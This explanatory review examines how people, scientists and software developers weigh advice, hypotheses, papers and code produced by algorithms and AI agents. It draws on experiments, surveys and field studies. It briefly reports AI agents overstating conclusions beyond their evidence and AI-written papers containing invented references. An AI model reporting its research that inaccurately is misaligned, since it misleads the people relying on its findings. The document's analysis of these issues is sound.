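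People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues said that the human advice came from one randomly chosen participant and that the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 participants. To be as accurate as possible, people should have moved their own estimates halfway towards the single person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's.

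The earlier formula for discounts works here because adopting a number takes no effort or money. People gave the algorithm more weight than the human adviser, so the source discount on the algorithm is 24 − 34, or −10 points. The warranted discount is 50 − 100, or −50 points. The excess discount is therefore −10 − (−50), or 40 points, so people showed algorithm appreciation but still underused the algorithm. A laboratory could make the same mistake if it trusted an AI system only slightly more than a new colleague when the system was far more reliable.

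### National security professionals and other experts

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed a person's weight and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions that year over a cyber attack, and whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017.

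The lay participants again gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave much less weight to advice in general (*d* = 0.60) and, in the researchers' words, "heavily discounted all advice sources". The label's effect differed only slightly between the two groups (*d* = 0.23). The professionals lacked the lay participants' preference for algorithms, but this doesn't show that they distrusted algorithms more than people.

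Among those who received "algorithm" advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay participants'. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring good advice, but the advice was not consistently good. They measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on the United Kingdom, but 1.55 on the sanctions, which happened although it gave them only a 12% chance. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.50 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show whether ignoring such advice usually reduces accuracy.

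The professionals also differed from the lay participants in ways other than expertise. All but three were men, they were seven years older on average, and they competed for a different prize. But the result fits two other studies. Jacobson and colleagues (2011), whom Logg and colleagues cite, found that when estimating verdicts, attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), cited in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who knew more about a subject relied less on a decision rule and did worse as a result.

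Doctors and psychologists have long shown similar resistance. When Paul Meehl reported in 1954 that simple statistical models predicted outcomes better than experts, clinical psychologists responded with "hostility and disbelief", according to Daniel Kahneman's later account. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that algorithms were about 10% more accurate on average. A clinician who always preferred their own judgement would therefore tend to lose accuracy, although the average is a poor guide to a particular patient with an unusual illness.

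Clinicians may also avoid algorithms, even accurate ones, because they worry about how others will judge them. Shaffer and colleagues (2013) found that people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A doctor who expects this reaction might avoid a program she trusts or hide that she uses it. Counting how often doctors follow a program would therefore not show what they think of it.

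### What explains the opposite results?

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who had not seen the model perform usually preferred it or were about evenly divided. Participants in the label experiments had no record of past errors. People may start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see them make mistakes.

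People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose estimate it would replace. Using the airline task, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people whose estimate should decide their bonus. When choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, so the difference came mainly from their higher opinion of their own estimates. An expert who rejects an algorithm may likewise do so because she trusts her own judgment, perhaps justifiably, and she might reject a colleague's advice just as quickly.

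Whether people prefer AI also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and did not think the task needed personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and estimating when an artist made a painting.

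Some of the aversion in that analysis may be warranted. People who correctly think an AI system is less capable than a human should prefer the human, and the analysis grouped studies by the systems' perceived capability, not their actual performance.

In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) examined two decades of consumer studies with 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). If one person rated an AI and another rated a human, the human would get the better rating about 56% of the time. The aversion has approached zero in the most recent years, particularly in judgements of competence and performance, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. Consumers are not experts, but this trend makes it risky to predict reactions to current AI systems from experiments done ten years ago.

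People who approve of an algorithm's advice in an experiment may still not use it at work. CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* cites a 2026 survey by WalkMe, a digital adoption company, in which more than half of white-collar employees abandoned their AI tools and went back to manual work. The survey result does not show how well the tools worked, so some employees may have had good reason to abandon them.

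### Letting people adjust the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output even slightly. In the first of four studies, they had 288 people predict school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They told participants that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

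Only 32% of people chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. People with the option to adjust also made more accurate predictions, because more of them started from the model's predictions. Those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles changed it by only 4.7 on average.

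An adjustable model is also more useful to anyone who can spot its errors, so higher uptake alone does not prove that people became less averse to algorithms. But in the third study, people's willingness to use the model did not depend on how much they could adjust it. If they had mainly wanted to correct errors, more of them should have chosen the model when they could adjust it more. In the fourth study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied, kept more confidence in it after it erred, and were more willing to use it again.

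People often make an algorithm's predictions worse when they adjust them. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people performed better over time when they could make only limited adjustments than when they could adjust freely. A scientist can change a forecast by a few points, but changing a reported result to feel more comfortable with it would be misconduct. She could instead choose extra checks or change the next experiment, but these studies did not test whether that kind of control has the same effect.

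*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists other proposed remedies, including letting people choose how an algorithm learns and showing them how it reaches its predictions. But Dietvorst and colleagues warned in their 2015 paper that transparency might put people off using an algorithm by making it obvious that the algorithm will err.

### Three weeks of compulsory use

A Chinese online education company had an algorithm that chose teachers for prospective students' trial lessons, but the sales staff used it for only about a fifth of bookings. They tended to save it for the students least likely to buy a course. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* describes a vicious cycle in which these weak prospects made the algorithm's results look poor, which confirmed the staff's low opinion of it.

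For *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu and colleagues randomly divided 171 sales staff into three groups in 2019. For three weeks, 59 had to use the algorithm to choose teachers, 53 had to choose manually and 59 could do either. The next month, the staff who had been forced to use the algorithm chose it for 15.8 percentage points more of their bookings than they otherwise would have, an increase of roughly three-quarters from a baseline of about 21%. They also used it more for promising students.

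Requiring staff to use the algorithm did not significantly change the share of trial lessons that led to a sale. Staff had therefore not lost many sales by avoiding it, but it could have saved them effort in choosing teachers.

Cao and colleagues argue that staff learned from experience rather than simply forming a habit, because those whose sales rates rose most during the trial used the algorithm most afterwards. This is good evidence that results mattered to staff, but some may have credited the algorithm with gains it didn't cause. Average sales rates rose by 1.64 percentage points in the compulsory group and by 1.56 in the group with a free choice, so most of the improvement would probably have happened without the algorithm. Staff were still right to conclude that it was no worse than choosing manually.

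The effect did not vary significantly with seniority, but the most senior category included everyone with more than 12 months in the job, so it is unclear whether a short trial would change the minds of people with decades of training. Thirty of the 171 staff left during the experiment, at similar rates in each group, so departures probably do not explain the result. In CUHK Business School's account, Cao warns that resistance may increase if employees feel pressured without a clear reason.

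### Distrust of machines and distrust of outsiders

Algorithm aversion and not-invented-here bias can have some of the same causes, including egocentric discounting and a threat to someone's role. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were less willing to choose an algorithm's judgment over their own than over a stranger's, and suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm could replace. NASA's scientists similarly feared for their roles when strangers solved their problems.

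Menon and Pfeffer argued that managers undervalue colleagues' ideas because they see more of those ideas' flaws. That cannot explain a result in *Algorithm Aversion*, where some people saw the flaws of both the model and the human but lost confidence mainly in the model. They may have believed that only people learn from their mistakes.

To separate bias against algorithms from bias against outsiders, researchers need to vary whether the source is human and whether it belongs to the recipient's group, while keeping the advice the same.

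| Source | From the reader's own laboratory | From another laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A teammate | An outside researcher |
| Machine | The laboratory's own AI agent | Another laboratory's AI agent |

Readers with not-invented-here bias would discount both the person and the machine from the other laboratory, while readers with algorithm aversion would discount the machines from both laboratories. Readers who simply overvalue their own judgement would discount all four sources about equally.

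In their label experiments, Logg and colleagues compared advice from algorithms with advice from human strangers, so the results don't show whether people would prefer a teammate's advice to an algorithm's. Dahlander and colleagues compared insiders with outsiders by hiding the names of people who proposed ideas, but their experiment involved no machines. The sales staff had less reason to see the algorithm as an outsider because it was their own company's, but their alternative was to choose teachers themselves. Their reluctance could therefore have come from distrust of the machine or confidence in their own choices.

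The experiments on favouring robots from one's own group varied both, but they did not measure belief. A scientist reading an AI system's proposal, or a developer reading its code, can also inspect much more than a single number, so the content may matter more to them than a label saying it came from an AI.

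## How do working scientists judge research produced by AI?

In the studies so far, most of scientists' stated objections to AI-generated hypotheses and papers concern the content. The largest study found that highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue AI-generated hypotheses, although they rated the hypotheses no lower. It did not test whether they would be as reluctant to pursue a human stranger's hypotheses.

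### Five hypotheses for each scientist

For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Honglin Bao, James Evans and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, factual background and authors' hypotheses. Then 26 AI models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

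One example puzzle is why people who are liable for one another's loans repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. The human hypothesis was that group members monitor and pressure each other. The models had to propose an explanation without seeing this one, and a similarity check removed background text that came too close to revealing it.

Each scientist received five different AI-generated hypotheses based on their own paper, chosen for variety. They rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether an experiment could test it) and probability of being true, then said how likely they would be to study it for a new paper. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

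### Separating rated quality from willingness

A scientist may decline to study a hypothesis because she thinks it is poor, or for some other reason. Bao and colleagues separated the two with a regression that predicts willingness from the quality ratings and from characteristics that should not matter if quality were all that counted. In simplified form:

willingness = 0.31 × *P* + 0.13 × *F* + 0.12 × *N* + 1.28 × *S* − 0.16 × *C* + other terms

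*P*, *F* and *N* are the hypothesis's ratings for probability, feasibility and novelty, each measured relative to that scientist's average so that generous raters don't distort the result. *S* is how closely the hypothesis resembles the scientist's own, also measured relative to their average. Software calculates this similarity from the meaning of the two texts, and a score of 1 means they match. *C* is the scientist's citation rank within their field, from 0 for the least cited to 1 for the most cited. The other terms include the field, the scientist's average ratings and their previous use of AI.

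If a scientist usually rates probability at 5 but gives one hypothesis a 7, the model predicts that her willingness to study it will be about 0.6 points higher (2 × 0.31) than for an otherwise identical hypothesis she rated 5. Probability mattered more than twice as much as novelty, so these scientists mostly preferred hypotheses they thought likely to be true over surprising ones.

The table compares the two possible biases with the effect of rated probability. The last column and the separate figures for each field are calculated from the reported coefficients.

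| Difference | Change in willingness | Same effect as changing rated probability by |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis is 0.1 more similar to the scientist's own | +0.13 | +0.4 points |
| Most cited scientist instead of least cited, all fields | −0.16 | −0.5 points |
| The same, social science | −0.51 | −1.6 points |
| The same, medicine | −0.12 | −0.4 points |
| The same, chemistry | −0.07 | −0.2 points |
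| The same, biology | −0.06 | −0.2 points |

### A preference for familiar ideas

Scientists were more willing to study hypotheses that resembled their own, even after controlling for rated quality. They also rated these hypotheses as more feasible and more probable, though less novel. This looks like favouritism, because resembling a scientist's own idea does not make a hypothesis true.

But the authors had usually just tested their own hypotheses, so if the data supported one, they had good reason to rate a similar AI hypothesis as probable. They probably also had the equipment and skills to pursue it, so part of the preference could reflect absorptive capacity. However, if they overrated familiar hypotheses out of pride, the regression would count the inflated ratings as real differences in quality and so understate the bias.

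The preference also differs from not-invented-here bias in that all five hypotheses came from an AI model, so even scientists who chose the most familiar one were choosing an outsider's idea. The result suggests that scientists will be least likely to support AI-generated ideas that are far from their own work, where outside ideas may be most useful.

### Why were highly cited scientists less willing?

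Citation rank affected willingness but had no significant effect on ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability. One would expect this if senior scientists recognized good ideas but turned them down because of their source. Bao and colleagues attribute the effect to "dislike and unwillingness to adopt".

Bao and colleagues did not measure dislike, however. Adopting a hypothesis in this survey meant starting a new paper, which takes months, and a highly cited scientist may already have more projects planned than she can finish. She would then turn down a student's good idea too. The effect is also modest, and the table shows that it comes mainly from social science. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors suggests that the effects in the other three fields are too small to distinguish from zero, although Bao and colleagues describe senior scientists in every field as more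 sceptical.

Bao and colleagues call the senior social scientists' scepticism "earned". Social scientists rated the AI hypotheses as less novel, less feasible and less probable than scientists in any other field did, and junior and senior researchers gave similar ratings. Bao and colleagues suggest that AI models tend to reproduce the most common view in their training data, which works badly in a field where researchers hold competing interpretations.

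This helps explain why social scientists as a group were less interested in the hypotheses, but not why a highly cited social scientist was less willing than a junior one who gave the same ratings, because the regression already accounts for those ratings. The senior scientist may have learned from experience to notice a weakness that the three ratings do not cover, or she may be biased. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the survey cannot show how much of her reluctance was an excess discount.

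### What the survey leaves open

Participants knew that AI had produced the hypotheses. The consent page also included a warning that some might be "intentionally weak", which could have lowered the ratings. The survey shows which scientists were less interested in AI ideas, and which of those ideas interested them less. But no group received the same hypotheses labelled as a human colleague's, so the survey can't show whether scientists discounted the ideas because they came from AI.

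About 6% of the invited scientists took part. They closely resembled non-respondents in age, productivity, citations and previous AI use, but the comparison could not include their opinions of AI. Some recipients sent Bao and colleagues hostile replies and others enthusiastic ones, so strong opinions may have influenced who answered.

Developers have since released much stronger models than those in the study, which included GPT-4o, o1, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A low opinion of the older models' ideas could be accurate without applying to the newer ones. The study deliberately left out computing and mathematics, so it includes few of the researchers closest to AI safety. It also asked only about untested ideas, while an AI research agent can supply an experiment and its results.

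### Two papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to carry out experiments and write a paper worthy of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

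David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave 2 out of 6, a "reject", to the agent's paper on whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent's other paper was about detecting when a model that analyses tables of data has become less accurate because new data differ from the old, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave it 1 out of 6, a "strong reject".

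Africa objected that the agent had picked its five personality traits by hand and that its results did not extend to ten. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which could exaggerate its success. Nguyen mainly objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. He also found that its alternative method largely repeated earlier research. Africa and Nguyen both found the papers hard to read.

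Both men knew that AI had written the papers, and both had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review, so preference for his own approach may have played a part. But most of the objections are about faults that other people can check. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. This is limited support, since it might have rejected good papers too.

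The experts also found strengths in both papers. Africa rated the originality of the paper on personality traits 3 out of 4, and Nguyen praised the honest account of limitations in the other paper. Both were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run real experiments without help. They noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled the experts' own early approaches. The agents abandoned these ideas after small tests and used less than half of their model budgets. Much of the experts' discounting of these two papers therefore seems warranted, although two cases, which Kirgis and colleagues chose themselves, are weak evidence of the average quality of agents' research. A repeat of the second project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems.

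A team that reads only the verdict of "reject" can miss a significant finding in a paper. In one rejected paper, an agent found that a model trained to imitate the style of harmful answers did not go on to behave harmfully more generally. Africa considered this finding significant because it went against expectations.

### The same paper with a different label

The most direct way to test whether scientists discount research because of its source would be to give human reviewers identical papers and change only the statement of who or what produced them. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) know of no study that has done this. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, they ran such a test on AI reviewers instead, using 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that requires authors to disclose their use of AI. They replaced each paper's disclosure with up to nine alternatives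 and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI models.

| What the statement reported | Effect on ratings, compared with "no AI" |
|---|---|
| Help with writing, code or research | No significant change for any reviewer |
| An AI agent ran the experiments and drafted the paper, and the authors reviewed each step | Significantly lower for three of the six reviewers |
| AI did everything | Lower on average for all six reviewers |

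The last statement also left out any human check of the work, while the others that reported AI use included the sentence "The authors take responsibility for the content," so some of that penalty may be for missing oversight. Even when the text is identical, a reviewer can be justified in rating a paper somewhat lower because of an AI label, since the paper alone can't show whether every reported experiment took place. The reviewers tested were also machines, and human scientists may react differently.

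The closest studies of people give mixed results. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar and colleagues asked machine-learning experts to rate abstracts written by people, written by a language model, or written by people and edited by a model. According to Leysen and colleagues, experts who knew how each abstract was produced rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that the fully AI-written abstracts scored lowest for quality and trust. But the abstracts differed in wording as well as origin, so readers may have just thought the AI's text was worse.

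*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly gave authors either a human-written or an AI-generated abstract, and told only some of them which it was. Leysen and colleagues summarize the result as showing that AI generation made no difference to decisions to accept. However, an abstract is a small part of a paper, and a reviewer who does not mind AI-written prose may still distrust an AI-run experiment.

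Labels may also affect whether authors disclose AI use. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that a bare statement of AI use can lead readers to judge a researcher before they know how anyone checked the output. Authors who expect this have a reason not to disclose. He and Bu (2026), whom Leysen and colleagues cite, estimated that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

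### AI-written papers in blind review

Reviewers who do not know that AI wrote a paper cannot discount it for that reason. Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases in which such papers did well. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers for blind review at a 2025 ICLR workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

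These cases show that AI-written papers can sometimes pass review, but they don't show that reviewers would have rejected the papers if they had been labeled as AI-written. Acceptance also involves a lot of luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many cheaply generated papers and publicize only those that are accepted.

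Reviewers who don't know that AI wrote a paper may trust it too much. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an analysis that found 100 invented references in 51 papers NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. They also cite an expert review that found noticeable plagiarism in 36% of AI-generated papers, though they give no comparable rate for human authors. A reviewer who knew that AI had written a paper might check its references and look for copied ideas. These extra checks would be reasonable, and they need not lower the rating of a paper that passed them.

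## How have professional software developers received AI-generated code?

Software developers provide the largest record of skilled workers deciding whether to use a machine's technical work. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. The estimate comes from a classifier trained to spot AI-written functions in over 30 million code changes by 160,000 developers.

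Code is easier to check than a scientific hypothesis. A developer can run it, test it and undo a change that causes trouble, so she can quickly find out whether her doubts are justified. Many developers say they do not trust AI's output, but most of them use it. In an experiment at Microsoft, engineers rated code no lower when a note said its author had used AI, although earlier experiments elsewhere had found a penalty.

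### Use rose while stated trust fell

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. For the first three years the question was "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?", according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

| Share of respondents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
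|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| View AI tools favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% |

The first two usage figures come from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). The third is the sum of the daily, weekly and monthly users in The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. The 84% that press reports often give for 2025 also includes people who only planned to use AI.

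In a separate question, Stack Overflow asked developers whether they trusted the accuracy of AI tools. The share who did fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Tech.co's *Survey*, which also reports the favourable views in the table. The share who actively distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% over the same period, according to TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI*. Only 2.5% of experienced developers highly trusted the output, compared with 6.1% of beginners.

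Trust could fall without anyone changing their mind if later adopters of AI were more sceptical than early ones. This probably explains only part of the drop. Trust would have fallen to about 34% only if none of the newcomers trusted AI, assuming that only users answered the trust question and that the 2024 users kept their opinions.

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of developers who used AI daily trusted it in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily use may have increased their trust, or developers who already trusted AI may have chosen to use it every day.

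The 2026 survey used different questions, so its results do not extend these trends. When asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", 17.2% of developers said they used none, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. The Japanese news site @IT reports in *PythonでもSQLでもない* (2026) that nearly half said they trusted AI when they could verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it with important decisions. These respondents chose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

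### What does a lack of trust mean?

The survey did not ask developers how much they trusted code written by colleagues, so a low trust score does not show that they discount code because AI wrote it. Software teams routinely check each other's work. At one company, colleagues reviewed 89% of proposed changes in the period before AI wrote most of the code. A developer who would not accept a teammate's code unread can truthfully say that she doesn't trust AI's code and still treat the two alike.

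The most common complaint in 2025 was about AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". According to The Decoder, these frustrated 66% of developers, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Developers learn of both problems by trying the code, and neither complaint depends on seeing the AI as an outsider.

A survey by JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, asked developers to compare AI's solutions with their own. According to *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions as slightly or clearly better, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years' experience. If developers overvalued their own work, as the origami makers did, they should have rated AI's solutions less favorably. The lower share among the most experienced developers could reflect pride or better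 coding ability.

### Were the doubts justified?

Early evidence gave experienced developers some reason for caution. In 2025 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly when they used AI tools from early that year. The trial measured speed, not the quality of the code or the developers' opinion of it.

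*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests why later studies found gains. The study followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that have become part of the product.

The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The announcement made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, so a short trial would have missed most of the gain.

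The gain also depended on the age of the code. After developers adopted AI, their output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. That fits the slowdown in METR's trial, whose developers worked on mature projects. Developers who maintain old systems may therefore be right to expect less from AI than those who are starting new ones.

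By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that both merged at about the same rate. If reviewers had been prejudiced against AI-authored code, they should have rejected more of it. The AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, so reviewers seem to have examined them more closely and then accepted them.

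The company's overall merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call "essentially flat", although the share of unmerged work rose from 9% to 15%. AI-authored work was no less likely to be merged than other work, so the AI label does not explain the fall.

The extra code did not cause an obvious drop in quality either. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code. The paper reports that AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which means only that AI seldom wrote the change that undid earlier code. The figure does not measure how often people had to undo AI's changes.

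He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. For example, a security flaw that nobody has found produces no revert. The other studies they cite have mixed results. Some found that AI code adds technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) and that developers rewrite agents' code more often. One controlled experiment found no penalty when other developers later worked on code written with AI. So developers have reasons to check AI code carefully, but the evidence doesn't show how much less they should trust it than a colleague's code.

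The setting also favoured adoption, with no limit on spending and strong pressure to use AI. Even so, 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never used either of the two tools the company tracked. Some may have been resisting AI, while others may have used a different tool or had little use for one.

### More code, but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that much of the extra code never becomes a finished product. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. After adopting all three generations of AI tools, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

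This could look like rejection, with people discarding most of what AI wrote. Demirer and colleagues explain it by a shortage of human effort at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally, a simplified version of one stage is:

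*Y* = (½ × *X*^−3 + ½ × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

*X* is the code that AI helps produce, *H* is the human effort spent on it, and *Y* is the stage's output. All three start at 1. Doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by about 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights on code and human effort are invented, but the example shows how a team could welcome all the code AI writes and still release little more software.

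The study did not observe why anyone left code unused, so prejudice could have played some part. But there was little sign in the market that companies were holding back valuable programs. Developers published more new apps in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users had not yet discovered them.

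### The same code with a different label

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. Each piece came with a randomly assigned note describing its author as a junior or very senior engineer who had or had not used AI.

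Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The estimated effect on the author's competence rating was a decrease of 0.03 on a standardized scale (95% confidence interval from a decrease of 0.13 to an increase of 0.06). The engineers did respond to seniority labels. They rated senior authors 0.18 higher than junior ones for competence, and rated the same code 0.15 higher when they thought a senior engineer had written it.

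Butler and colleagues did not ask the engineers whether they had seen the note about AI, so some may have overlooked it. At least some noticed it, since 12% of the reviews of AI-labelled code mentioned AI in the written feedback the researchers checked, compared with 3% of the other reviews. The ratings also had no consequences, because nobody had to merge or maintain the code.

Earlier experiments that Butler and colleagues describe did find a penalty. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (*d* = −0.46) and was close to zero among those who had (*d* = −0.02). Almost 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, which may be why they showed no penalty.

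People who dislike AI are less likely to adopt it, so a weaker bias among AI users doesn't show that using AI removes the bias. The experiment that made sales staff use an algorithm for three weeks is better evidence that experience can change behaviour, because the staff who had to use it were chosen at random. The Chinese result also concerns the engineer's competence, and a reviewer might think less of a colleague for relying on AI but still approve the code.

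An AI research agent differs from the AI in both studies because it does most of the work itself. The Microsoft engineers read that a person had written the code with AI's help, and that person remained responsible for it. Huang and colleagues labeled some code changes as written entirely by a machine, and engineers rejected these more often than changes labeled as written by a person. However, that study predates large language models, when engineers had good reason to expect less of a machine. Repeating it with current engineers and an autonomous agent would be more informative.

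Surveys can't replace such an experiment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers matched questions about pull requests by humans and by AI, but warns that the cases they remembered may have differed in quality and risk as well as authorship. People are also bad at reporting what influences them. In one eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite, every participant looked at the author's picture, but only 2% reported doing so.

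### Approving code without reading it

Developers may distrust AI-generated code and still not always check it. *AIコーディングが日常化* (@IT, 2026) reports a Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers, in which 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and the other 52% may have checked most of the time. Still, a team that measured only stated trust would overestimate how carefully its developers check AI-generated code.

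At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as the amount of code grew.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. By a rough calculation, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests that received an approval without any comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment, though some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

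AI-authored pull requests were as likely to receive a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month. The company had more code than its staff could read, and it sent much of it to automated reviewers. A high acceptance rate under these conditions is weak evidence that people valued the code, because many changes were never judged by a person.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% for those without.

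The fall in both groups might mean that reviewers had less time for everyone's code. But the study could identify AI code only where the AI left traces, so some of the code counted as human was probably AI-generated too. Comments per line could also fall because AI writes longer programs for the same task. The gap in review rates is harder to dismiss, and it is the opposite of what not-invented-here bias would produce, because AI code received less scrutiny before people used it.

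### Which lessons apply to research findings?

Developers can use code from a source they distrust because testing it often takes little effort. A one-minute test can reveal a wrong calculation, whoever wrote the code, and reverting the code can undo the damage. This fits the 2026 survey, in which many developers trusted AI when they could verify its work, but few trusted it to make important decisions.

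Some research output can be checked in the same way as code. If an AI research agent reports a bug in a laboratory's analysis software, a colleague can reproduce the bug and confirm that the fix works. Researchers may accept such findings as readily as developers accept AI-generated code, even if they have a low opinion of the agent.

Many claims have no equivalent of a software test. One of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues tried a few signals for detecting a failing model and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. That conclusion would have been unjustified even if the agent's code had passed every test. Checking it would have required new experiments, which take far more work than running a program. A researcher who doubts such a claim might set it aside without learning whether she was right, so bias could last longer among researchers than it does among developers.

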